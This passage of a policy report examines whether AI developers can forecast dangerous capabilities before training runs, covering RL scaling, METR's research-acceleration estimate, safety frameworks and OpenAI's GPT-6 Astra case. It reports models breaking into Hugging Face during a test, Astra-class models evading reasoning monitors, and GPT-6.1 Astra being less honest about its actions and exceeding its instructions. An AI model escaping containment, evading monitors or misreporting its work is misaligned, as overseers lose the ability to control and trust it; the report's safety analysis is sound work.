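Before pretraining, the method is even less useful, because the base model that RL will start from doesn't exist yet. The larger Scout model beat the 8-billion-parameter model's final result with a sixth of the RL compute, so a curve fitted to one model can't simply be applied to a bigger one. Khatri and colleagues say a natural next step would be a formula that covers pretraining compute, model size and RL data together. A developer deciding whether to start a large RL run, as OpenAI was in August 2026, avoids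 this problem because it already has the base model.

The experiments were also small by frontier standards. A cluster of 100,000 chips, like the one in the hypothetical 90-day run, could do 100,000 GPU-hours of work in one hour.

### From mathematics problems to long attacks

Khatri and colleagues mostly predicted scores on held-out problems from the collection they had trained on. The larger model and the longer runs also did better on AIME, a mathematics competition outside that collection. But when the team trained on small batches of problems, scores on outside tests stopped improving early while scores on the held-out problems kept rising. A developer could therefore predict its RL curve correctly and still be wrong about the result of a dangerous-capability test.

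Long agent tasks differ even more from these experiments. Each answer in the experiments was a single piece of text that a program could check, whereas an agent attacking a network may take hundreds of actions and change its plan as it sees the results. Khatri and colleagues left RL on such tasks to future research. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) continues the work on scaling RL and examines how best to increase the compute used to generate attempts.

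Agent tasks may be harder to forecast because the algorithm learns by comparing the model's 16 attempts at each problem. If all 16 fail or all 16 succeed, it learns nothing from that problem.

If a base model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts at a hard exploit task, and RL rewards only complete success, a group of 16 attempts has only a 1.6 per cent chance of including a success. That chance rises to 15 per cent at one success in 100 and 81 per cent at one in ten. Raising the base model's success rate from 0.1 to 1 per cent would barely change its test score, but about nine times as many groups would contain a success for RL to learn from. A small improvement in pretraining could therefore lead to a large one after RL. Developers can reduce this effect by giving partial credit or starting with easier tasks, though those choices also change the curve forecasters must predict.

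### When the large run uses a different recipe

RL recipes are still changing quickly, and small changes can matter a lot. In Khatri and colleagues' early experiments, the software that generated answers and the software that trained on them calculated slightly different probabilities for the same tokens. Using more precise numbers in the model's last layer to reduce this mismatch raised the predicted ceiling from 52 to 61 per cent. Extrapolating from the earlier runs would have suggested that no amount of RL compute could get the model past 52 per cent.

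How much the fix helps depends on the rest of the recipe. When the team removed the fix from its final recipe, the 8-billion-parameter model did about as well as before, but Scout did worse. A developer that had tested the fix only on the smaller model might have judged it unnecessary.

Short runs can also favour the wrong training recipe. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but raised the level at which its performance plateaued. Larger batches also looked worse at first and better later. A forecast based on short runs with the recipe that wins early will be too low if the developer then switches to a better recipe for the large run.

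Repeating the small runs with the new recipe would fix this, if the recipe is ready in time. Khatri and colleagues found that runs with the same settings gave ceilings within about 2 points of one another, much less than the 9 points from the precision fix. But they could extrapolate reliably only from stable recipes, and some of their early variants became unstable after about 4,000 GPU-hours. A developer can't tell from a shorter run whether a recipe will become unstable later.

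### What an improvement is worth in compute

Researchers can compare improvements as different as a web browser and a better prompt by converting each into an equivalent increase in training compute. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues defined a technique's compute-equivalent gain as the increase in training compute that would have raised the score by the same amount. They used published results to estimate the gain from techniques such as tool use, better prompting and choosing the best of several answers. Most techniques had estimated gains of more than fivefold, and some of more than twentyfold. Where a technique required fine-tuning, this typically used less than 1 per cent as much compute as the original training.

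A gain of this kind moves the model to the right on a forecast curve, as if its developer had trained it with more compute. On the curve that Ruan and colleagues fitted to Llama 2 models on GSM8K, a fivefold gain multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 4.2, and a twentyfold gain multiplies them by 14.

| Forecast without the improvement | Score after a fivefold gain | Score after a twentyfold gain |
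|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 13% |
| 10% | 32% | 61% |
| 50% | 81% | 93% |

A forecast of 10 per cent could be right for the base model but 22 points too low for the model attackers would use. The same gain raises the score much less near the bottom of the curve, so testing a technique on a weak model may not reveal its value.

These conversions are rough. A browser may help a lot on a research task and not at all on arithmetic, and two techniques that each give a fivefold gain won't necessarily give a 25-fold gain together. The 2023 figures also predate reasoning models, so they are a poor guide to how much post-training helps now.

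Pimpale and colleagues collected agent results that allow a somewhat newer estimate, in time instead of compute. Outside teams raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench Verified by improving the agent software, without changing the model. On Pimpale and colleagues' forecast for simple agents, a rise that large would take about 14 months.

A developer can reduce this error by forecasting the score with the best tools it has, then repeating the forecast assuming a further fivefold gain. If the second forecast crosses a capability threshold and the first doesn't, the developer's conclusion depends on nobody finding a better technique.

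### AI that speeds up AI research

Forecasts face a bigger problem than a one-time fivefold gain if developers start finding improvements faster than before, and METR has evidence that this is happening at Anthropic. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The data included training compute, staffing and benchmark scores for unreleased models.

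METR estimated that Anthropic's progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance, though other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they mostly use AI as an assistant and that it rarely does research entirely on its own.

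A forecast based on training compute will be too low if methods start improving faster while compute grows as before. Past models' scores rose partly because the models had more compute and partly because researchers kept finding better methods. A curve fitted to those scores against compute includes both effects, so extending it assumes that methods will keep improving at the old rate relative to compute.

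Suppose a developer's last model scored 20 per cent, and the curve predicts 50 per cent for a model with ten times the compute. The table shows what the new model would score if each increase in compute now came with more progress than before. It assumes that compute grows at its previous pace and that the log odds of success rise in proportion to the index. The last column gives the equivalent error for a forecast based on dates.

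| Rate of progress relative to the past | Where the figure comes from | Actual score when the forecast is 50% | Actual wait when the forecast is 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | METR's lowest alternative analysis | 53% | 10.9 months |
| 1.4 | Models from all developers | 64% | 8.6 months |
| 1.9 | METR's main estimate | 78% | 6.3 months |
| 2.8 | Top of the 95% interval | 92% | 4.3 months |

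If METR's main estimate is right, the compute-based forecast would be 28 points too low, and a developer expecting a year's warning would get about six months.

A model ladder trained with the latest methods avoids part of this error because it includes every improvement that exists when the developer trains it, but it misses later ones. If six months pass between training the ladder and finishing the frontier model's post-training, researchers working 1.9 times as fast as before will make the progress that used to take about eleven months.

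Forecasters outside the company face an additional delay because they can fit trends only to public models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's data included three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* explains that adding recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, the figure Anthropic had published with its Haiku model, to 1.9. Someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept the same pace.

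Anthropic makes forecasts about its own models, and METR lists forecasts of a future model's metrics among the data it received. Comparing those forecasts with the eventual results would provide some of the best evidence on whether a company can predict such changes.

### How solid is the 1.9?

The estimate depends heavily on how the analysis is done. METR got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 with other reasonable choices, so the true uncertainty is wider than the 95 per cent interval, which starts at 1.5. One such choice is which models to count, so Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, a separate analysis of the same kind of question, prepares its data in four ways. One keeps only models that set a record on release, and another keeps the main numbered releases from three large companies.

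Including models from all developers lowers METR's estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the first explanation is right, part of the apparent acceleration is an error in the baseline. METR also says Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any return to a normal pace look like an acceleration.

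Another possible explanation is a one-off increase in model size. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written before METR's study, noted that Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggested that it was about five times larger. A jump like that would bring forward progress that was coming anyway, and the old pace would then resume. Todd found this more plausible than the idea that Anthropic's researchers had become three times as fast. METR's finding on training compute and the progress of the later internal models both count against this explanation, but outsiders can't examine the data behind either.

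The index also measures only well-specified tasks, which a program or another model can grade. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warned progress on messier work may not have sped up as much. This limitation matters more for some dangerous capabilities than for others. It is easy to check whether an exploit works, so progress in hacking may well have sped up along with the index. Helping a novice through a failed laboratory procedure is harder to grade, and the estimate is weak evidence about progress there.

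Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures in informal Slack polls, where users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them around 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), because people put little effort into them and because one person's speed-up isn't the same as the whole company's. A researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for chips to run the experiment.

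METR also gives reasons its estimate could be too low. Some growth rates seemed to have risen further just before the study ended, and automating more research tasks could speed up progress again. METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about the possible bottlenecks several times and wasn't confident.

The most serious complaint is that almost nobody can check the work. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) objects that the public got METR's verdict without the evidence for it. He also points out that in August Anthropic had publicly said its research speed-up was "not yet" a factor of two. METR, using figures from the private version of the same report, calculated 1.97 for one leading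 indicator.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. That is a reasonable argument for withholding the methods, but a less convincing one for withholding past forecasts and their errors, which could probably be published with much less risk.

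Forecasting at several rates, including no acceleration, and checking whether the conclusion changes would be safer than simply multiplying every trend by 1.9. Most of METR's analyses point towards some acceleration, and well-informed people had underestimated it. thezvi writes that METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

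Anthropic may also have been slow to recognise how capable its models had become. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for risks from automated AI research.

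## What do developers and regulators require before a run, and has a warning ever come in advance?

METR's doubt about Anthropic's July models concerned a threshold that finished models may already have crossed. Developers' safety policies are mostly designed to catch this kind of problem. They impose a duty to test, under which the developer must evaluate a model once it exists, at least in a partly trained form, and act on the result. A duty to forecast is much rarer. It would require the developer to state before a run what result it expects, or how large a run it can safely do.

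The difference matters most for abilities that are dangerous during development. If a model can do harm only once outsiders use it, the developer can test the finished model and add safeguards before release. But if a model can break out of its test environment, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026, the developer needs safeguards in place before running the test.

### What the policies require

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve companies as of December 2025. Nine of the policies set capability thresholds, nine specify when or how often the company will evaluate its models, and eight set conditions for halting development. METR groups the contents under nine headings, none of which is forecasting, so forecasting isn't standard practice, though an individual policy could still include it.

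The operative words in several of these documents, as METR quotes them, refer to a model that the developer can already examine.

| Document | Operative words | What triggers action |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2.2 | A threshold "tells us when we need to upgrade our protections" | A model that has become sufficiently advanced |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | "If a model under development reaches a Critical capability threshold" | A model in development |
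| Meta's Frontier AI Framework | "If a frontier AI is assessed to have reached the critical risk threshold" | An assessment |
| Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework | "When evaluations demonstrate" that a model has crossed a threshold | Test results |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | "whether a frontier model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk" | An assessment |

OpenAI's Critical threshold gives a developer the strongest reason to forecast a model's capabilities, because it requires safeguards during development and these take time to build. But the requirement applies only once a model reaches the threshold, even if OpenAI predicted that it would.

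Forecasting was an explicit aim of the framework's first version, published in December 2023. According to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, OpenAI introduced it as a description of its processes to "track, evaluate, forecast, and protect against catastrophic risks". In practice, it relied on frequent testing, and OpenAI would evaluate its models at least every time effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) doubled. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, thezvi liked the framework's separate thresholds for deployment and further training. He added that no team of testers can elicit every capability the public eventually will, so developers have to extrapolate beyond what they can demonstrate and set their thresholds accordingly.

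Frequent testing can replace a forecast only if a model's abilities don't rise too far between tests. On the curve that Ruan and colleagues fitted to Llama 2 models on GSM8K, a model that scores 30 per cent would score 44 per cent after a doubling of compute and 59 per cent after a fourfold increase. A developer that wants to act before the score reaches 50 per cent would get a warning in time if it tested at every doubling, but not if it tested only at every fourfold increase.

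Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework deals with this by setting its alert thresholds below the critical capability levels, at which a model "may pose heightened risk of severe harm" without mitigation. Choosing how far below requires a rough forecast of how much a model could improve in the meantime, even if nobody writes it down.

Anthropic's policy included a forecasting step until its third version, which came out in 2026. After fully assessing a model, the company was to forecast informally whether more training and elicitation would raise the test results before the next assessment. This is useful, but it starts from a model Anthropic has already tested and covers only a short period.

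The clearest duty to forecast is in the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI under the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign it must define measurable risk tiers, including, as quoted by METR, "at least one systemic risk tier that has not been reached by the model". They must also estimate when they will have a model that reaches a higher tier than their existing ones. Defining the next tier in advance makes this estimate possible. But a developer could estimate the date by extrapolating from its past results, without predicting the results of any particular run.

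OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 is the company's public summary of the safety framework it keeps under the Code. It has three tiers for cyberattacks, three for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and three for loss of control, but it doesn't estimate when a model will reach any of them. The evaluations it describes take place before deployment. Its closest equivalent to a forecast is a requirement to document why a model's risks are acceptable, including "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold".

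OpenAI may have made estimates despite the missing dates, because the document is a summary and the full framework could contain them. When it published the summary, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and covers internal practices that go beyond what the law requires. But outsiders can't check an estimate that OpenAI doesn't publish, or find out later whether it was right.

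### METR's template for an explicit commitment

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is an example framework for developers whose models are still behind the frontier, and it would place a more demanding duty on them. The developer chooses inexpensive benchmarks and sets a score limit for each. METR leaves the limits blank but lists reference scores to help set them. On BioLP-Bench, a test of understanding biological laboratory protocols, the average expert scores 38.4 per cent, and two OpenAI models from 2024, o1 and GPT-4o, score 33 and 20 per cent. The limits should be well below all of these scores.

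The developer then fits scaling laws to its models' scores so far and works out how much compute it could use before a model exceeded a limit. Suppose the limit is 15 per cent, and its models score 5 per cent with 10^23 FLOP and 10 per cent with 10^24. If the log odds of a correct answer rise steadily with the logarithm of compute, each tenfold increase in compute adds 0.75 to the log odds. Going from 10 to 15 per cent requires another 0.46, or about 4.2 times the compute. The developer should therefore expect to exceed the limit at about 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP, and it can work this out before it launches a run of that size.

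Staff periodically forecast when the company's models may reach the limits, and share these forecasts with the chief executive and the rest of the company. Every three to six months, they also give an outside auditor the models' scores, along with the scaling laws or the estimated dates.

Stricter rules apply once a model exceeds a limit. Before scaling up a leading model, the developer must write a "pre-scaleup safety case", which uses test results, scaling laws and transcripts of the model's behaviour to show that the next round of training won't take the model past a hazardous threshold unless the necessary safeguards are in place. The case also specifies how much scaling up would be safe, and a third party must approve it. The developer commits not to train beyond the approved amount.

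METR's template makes the forecast binding, because a developer can't scale up a leading model until it has made a convincing case for doing so. A lack of evidence about the next model therefore counts against training it, whereas an ordinary duty to test would let the developer train the model and then test it.

The template also addresses some of the ways a forecast can fail. The developer must fit scaling laws to elicitation effort as well as training compute, and repeat the full evaluation at every fourfold increase in effective compute and at least every six months, to catch improvements in post-training. In the BioLP-Bench example, a new technique worth five times the compute would raise the existing model's score from 10 to about 16 per cent, putting it over the limit without any new pretraining.

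METR acknowledges that the stricter rules may not be adequate for the most advanced developers. Forecasts would also be much harder to make for them. A small model can earn a few points on an inexpensive benchmark, so the developer has a curve to extend. For advanced cyberattack, the template suggests tasks as complex as leading experts can complete. Small models would probably score zero on all of these, so the template's scaling laws would work best for the developers whose models are least dangerous.

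### How OpenAI found out about Astra

GPT-6 Astra is the best-documented case of a developer finding that a model may have crossed its highest threshold. Most of the dates come from OpenAI's own posts.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February | OpenAI deploys the first model it treats as High for cybersecurity |
| 11 to 13 July | Other OpenAI models break into Hugging Face during a test |
| After the break-in | OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, including some of Astra's training |
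| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it can't rule out that Astra is Critical |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that its largest planned RL run is still on hold |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts the run |
| 1 September | OpenAI declares Astra Critical |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases Astra |

OpenAI's announcement of 7 August followed tests of a model that already existed. The company wrote that its preliminary evaluations were strong enough that "we cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time". It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* reported that the evidence came from evaluations over the previous several days, along with assessments by outside experts. SiliconANGLE quotes OpenAI's post as dating the conclusion to "last night".

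OpenAI then spent 25 days gathering enough evidence to declare the threshold reached. Some of that evidence would have been very hard to predict as a score. OpenAI reports that during the test built from recent browser flaws, Astra found two previously unknown flaws and used them in its attack. In another assessment, it built an attack that took effect when the browser opened a web page, escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

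Lead time is the interval between a warning and the moment the predicted capability exists. For Astra it was zero at best, because the model presumably already had the capability when OpenAI tested it in early August. The announcement came four weeks before the release, enough time to strengthen safeguards against outside misuse. But it came late for risks during development, and OpenAI had to pause any internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements.

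A forecast would have been valuable because the safeguards took a lot of work. In its post of 18 August, OpenAI describes isolating workloads that run code written by models, cutting the riskier ones off from the internet, and monitoring Astra whenever it is used with tools. It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the activity it covers. It says the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and many workloads were still waiting to move to the new environments. With a month's warning, OpenAI could have done some of this while training continued.

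### What the hold on the large run was for

OpenAI says that the larger RL runs it held back were for future versions of Astra. The run that had made Astra dangerous was not among them. OpenAI had a warning about the future versions before it committed the RL compute, because it had tested their predecessor and found it close to or past the threshold. This is the most favourable example of an advance warning in the record, but it came after pretraining and depended on having a strong model to test.

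OpenAI's stated reasons for the hold also had little to do with predicting capabilities. OpenAI meant the smaller runs and tests to assess the model's behaviour, check the safeguards and provide more evidence of alignment. It restarted the large run once it had met new requirements for the training environment, four days before it declared Astra Critical. Researchers could have used the smaller runs to fit a curve like Khatri and colleagues' and predict what the large run would add, but neither post mentions this.

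Astra's test results may not have caused the hold. OpenAI was also responding to the Hugging Face break-in, and neither post gives the hold's start date, so the early August results may only have prolonged it.

### What OpenAI could have known before pretraining

Neither post mentions a forecast of Astra's hacking ability made before pretraining, or when pretraining began. OpenAI would have known the planned compute and could have forecast the loss. But its chief scientist later wrote in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that it wasn't clear in advance at which losses the new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics would appear.

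OpenAI also had general reasons to expect its next big model to be very good at hacking. It had rated a model High in February, so Critical was the next threshold. In May, the UK's AI Security Institute published results showing that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's own GPT-5.5 were well ahead of the previous trend in hacking. But these results didn't show whether the next model would cross the Critical threshold, and OpenAI may have started pretraining Astra before any of this was known.

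The post of 18 August contains one hint that OpenAI was looking further ahead. It cites "the signals we are seeing from upcoming model progress" as a reason for a broader approach than the existing framework. OpenAI did not explain what these signals were, and they could include forecasts or just early results from models in training.

### Safety cases for training runs

OpenAI's guidelines of 28 September set out what the safety documentation for a frontier RL run should contain. OpenAI hopes these documents will eventually become safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk used in other safety-critical industries. It doesn't expect to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because of "the emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". That is, it is hard to argue that a system will be safe when nobody can fully predict what it will be able to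 do.

The technical part of the guidelines covers alignment training, containment and monitoring. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the measures include removing training tasks that reward cheating, keeping tamper-proof records of what agents do, and limiting how often a model recognises that it is being tested. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment or the decision to start pretraining.

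The guidelines give several people the power to stop a run. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese-language account in the financial press, describes the procedure in the most detail. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the safety case, assesses the risk independently and writes a dissent report, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. They include the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert within a set time, training pauses automatically. If someone finds a new problem that could invalidate the case, such as a security flaw, the developer must activate its plan for pausing every affected run.

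Neither account lists a capability forecast among the requirements, nor does thezvi's outline of OpenAI's guidelines in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The guidelines, as these writers describe them, require the developer to argue that training will be safe given the alignment work, containment and monitoring. METR's template requires the developer to argue that the next round of training won't take the model past a threshold.

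But an argument about containment still depends on how capable the model will become, because a sandbox that can hold it at the start of a run may not hold it at the end. OpenAI's guidelines recommend repeatedly using checkpoints from frontier runs to attack the sandboxes and surrounding infrastructure, then fixing any gaps. This makes a long-range forecast less necessary, because the developer only has to be confident that the model won't improve too much before the next checkpoint. The approach works less well if an ability appears suddenly or the model hides what it can do.

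How well monitoring works also depends on a model's capabilities. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reports that models of Astra's class could evade the monitors that read their written reasoning, mainly when testers instructed them to. If later models become better at evading monitors, a safety case that was convincing at the start of a run could fail partway through. Forecasting that ability would arguably help reviewers more than forecasting another exploit score.

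thezvi welcomed the guidelines as far better than existing practice, but he doubted that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. He worries about relying on a list of known risks. The worry applies with particular force to training, where the model may gain an ability that nobody put on the list. The dissent report would be a natural place to raise this possibility, since its writer has to assess the risk independently.

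OpenAI has since put part of this into practice. *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review to move from research to internal use, and another to move from internal use to release. The company's strongest models now attack the training environment continuously. Training is part of the research stage, so the review at the end of that stage happens when a model already exists to evaluate.

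The outside experts starting to examine OpenAI's work have a similar focus. On 16 November, the company signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, four organisations that study or evaluate AI models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying the initial assessments focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. Apollo, for instance, will examine whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers, and whether anyone would detect it. The assessors can get access to checkpoints and training data, so they would be well placed to check a capability forecast, but the announced plans don't include one.

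Tests can catch changes in how a model behaves that a forecast of its capabilities would miss. In September, for example, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more willing to exceed its instructions.

### Warnings that did come early

Biology provides a better example of an advance warning than Astra does. In early 2025, OpenAI tested versions of deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, before adding safeguards. METR quotes OpenAI's finding that they were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats". OpenAI raised its risk rating for biology to high later that year, so the warning was correct and came months ahead.

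OpenAI predicted this change better than most respondents to Binksmith and colleagues' survey, who had thought it unlikely. OpenAI had the advantage of having tested a model that was close to the threshold. It also controlled the rating, which makes its prediction somewhat easier to fulfil. The warning didn't include a score, a date or an amount of compute, so the company couldn't have used it to tell whether a particular run would cross the threshold.

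By contrast, after Google DeepMind's cyber alert for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro have so far both stayed below the critical level. The two cases show that a developer whose model is "close to the threshold" may be a few months from crossing it or more than two models away.

Neither warning was a forecast made before training. The best-known forecasts developers have published of their own models' test scores are OpenAI's for GPT-4, on short Python functions, and Meta's for Llama 3, on school science. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework and its posts of 18 August and 1 September 2026 contain no predicted score on a dangerous-capability test for Astra or any later model.

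Developers may well make such forecasts privately. Anthropic gave METR forecasts of a future model's metrics for the study of its research speed, so at least one company predicts its models' results in some form. This doesn't show that the forecasts covered dangerous capabilities or that Anthropic made them before committing the compute.

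## How accurate must a forecast be to justify a warning before compute is committed?

Suppose a developer privately forecasts that its planned model will score 45 per cent on an exploit test, and has decided that a score of 60 per cent would require much stronger safeguards. Whether it should start preparing those safeguards depends on how far off the forecast could be.

If forecast errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points, a model forecast to score 15 points below the threshold has about a 7 per cent chance of crossing it. With a standard deviation of 20 points, the chance is about 23 per cent. Both standard deviations are realistic, since the six methods that Pimpale and colleagues back-tested had typical errors of 8 to 20 points.

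In the more accurate case, an 80 per cent range would run from 32 to 58, which is below the threshold. In the other case, it would run from 19 to 71. A developer shouldn't treat a range below the threshold as an all-clear, because there is still a 10 per cent chance that the score will be above the range.

These calculations also assume that forecasts are too high as often as they are too low. If a method's forecasts tend to be 10 points too low, as can easily happen when post-training improves, the developer should expect a score of 55. The chance of crossing the threshold is then 31 per cent, even with a standard deviation of 10.

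### Twenty runs and two warning levels

Now suppose the developer plans twenty runs, four each with forecasts of 25, 35, 45, 55 and 65 per cent. The developer could warn only when the forecast reaches the threshold of 60 per cent, or it could warn at 45 per cent or above to allow for forecast error. A miss is a model that reaches the threshold without a warning, and a false alarm is a warning about a model that stays below it. The table gives the average number of each.

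| Standard deviation | Expected crossings | Warning level | Warnings | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 4.3 | 60 | 4 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 10 points | 4.3 | 45 | 12 | 7.7 | 0.03 |
| 20 points | 5.5 | 60 | 4 | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| 20 points | 5.5 | 45 | 12 | 7.1 | 0.6 |

With the less accurate method, warning only at 60 misses more than half of the crossings. Warning at 45 catches most of them, but seven of the twelve warnings are false alarms. To choose between these levels, the developer has to decide how bad each kind of mistake would be.

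Weather forecasters have a standard way to decide when a forecast justifies acting. In *Predictability and economic value*, Richardson describes a user who can pay a cost C to prevent a possible loss L. The user pays C after every warning, whether or not the event would have happened, and loses L after every miss. The cheapest long-run policy is to act whenever the probability of the event is greater than C/L. One study put this ratio at 0.125 for gritting roads in winter, so a road authority should grit when the chance of ice is above 12.5 per cent.

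A developer with the same ratio should act on the forecast of 45 if the standard deviation is 20, because the chance of crossing the threshold is then 23 per cent, but not if the standard deviation is 10. When the forecast is below the threshold, a less accurate forecast can therefore justify a warning that a more accurate one wouldn't.

The next table shows the total cost of the twenty runs under four policies. Each warning costs one unit, which covers security work and delay.

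| Standard deviation | Cost of a miss | Never warn | Warn at 60 | Warn at 45 | Always warn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 2 | 9 | 7 | 12 | 20 |
| 10 points | 10 | 43 | 19 | 12 | 20 |
| 10 points | 50 | 215 | 80 | 13 | 20 |
| 20 points | 2 | 11 | 10 | 13 | 20 |
| 20 points | 10 | 55 | 35 | 18 | 20 |
| 20 points | 50 | 274 | 159 | 41 | 20 |

The higher warning level is better when a miss is only twice as bad as a warning, and the lower level is better when a miss is ten times as bad. When a miss is fifty times as bad, the less accurate forecast is useless and the developer should prepare for a crossing on every run, because even the runs with a forecast of 25 have a 4 per cent chance of crossing, and preparation is worthwhile at 2 per cent.

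The best policy also depends on how common crossings are. Suppose only one run in twenty crosses the threshold and a miss counts as a loss of ten units. The less accurate method still catches the same share of crossings and gives false alarms on the same share of safe runs as before. Warning at 45 now leads to a loss of 11 units, more than the 10 from never warning, because nearly all the warnings are false. Warning at 60 leads to a loss of 8. A low warning level therefore makes most sense for the developer's largest runs, which are the most likely to cross.

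These totals are averages, but a developer that launches a few enormous runs may care more about avoiding the worst outcome. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) gives an example in which freezing days occur once a month on average and protecting against one costs a tenth as much as suffering it. A forecaster who wants to minimise the average loss should accept false alarms on 8 per cent of the other days, but this rises to 23 per cent if the aim is to minimise an extreme loss, one that the total would rarely exceed. The second aim seems closer to a developer's position, since a developer may not be able to recover from one very bad miss.

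The cost-loss rule assumes that preparation prevents the whole loss. If the loss from a miss is ten times the cost of preparation, but safeguards would prevent only half of that loss, the developer should act when the forecast probability reaches 20 per cent instead of 10.

### How small the error has to be

The same rule gives the accuracy a developer needs before it can rely on a forecast of 45 and not prepare.

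| Cost of a miss, relative to a warning | Highest acceptable chance of crossing | Largest acceptable standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 11.7 points |
| 50 | 2% | 7.3 points |
| 100 | 1% | 6.4 points |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 4.9 points |

Pimpale and colleagues' best method had an error of 8.2 points on ordinary benchmarks. In this example, that would be accurate enough only if a miss did less than about 30 times as much harm as a warning. For a serious cyber or biological threshold, the ratio could easily be much higher. But a forecast of 30 would be twice as far from the threshold, so the developer could tolerate twice the error. Existing methods may therefore be accurate enough to justify not warning when a model is forecast to score far below a threshold, but not when it is forecast to score close to it.

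The bottom rows are the least trustworthy, because they depend on how often very large errors occur. A developer would need hundreds of past forecasts to check whether an estimated 1 per cent chance is accurate, and it will have far fewer.

### When an accurate forecast is too late

A correct forecast is of limited use if the developer can't finish its safeguards before the model becomes dangerous. Suppose pretraining takes 90 days, post-training takes another 60, and the dangerous capability appears on the last day. If the necessary security work takes 180 days, it has to start at least 30 days before pretraining does. Security work can be slow. About a month after OpenAI discovered the Hugging Face break-in, it still had many workloads to move to safer environments.

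| When the developer gets the warning | Lead time | Compared with the security work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days before launch | 210 days | 30 days to spare |
| Launch day | 150 days | 30 days short |
| Day 18, a fifth of the way through pretraining | 132 days | 48 days short |
| Day 90, when pretraining ends | 60 days | 120 days short |
| Day 150, when the model is finished | None | 180 days short |

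Even a perfect forecast, if made on the day the training run launches, would come 30 days too late for the developer to keep to its schedule safely. The developer could still use it to postpone the run or to pause before post-training. A rougher forecast made two months earlier might be more valuable, provided the developer had settled enough of the training recipe by then to make one.

According to the Frontier Model Forum, testing whether a model near a threshold has a particular dangerous skill also takes between a few days and a couple of weeks, and longer if the results warrant a more realistic simulation.

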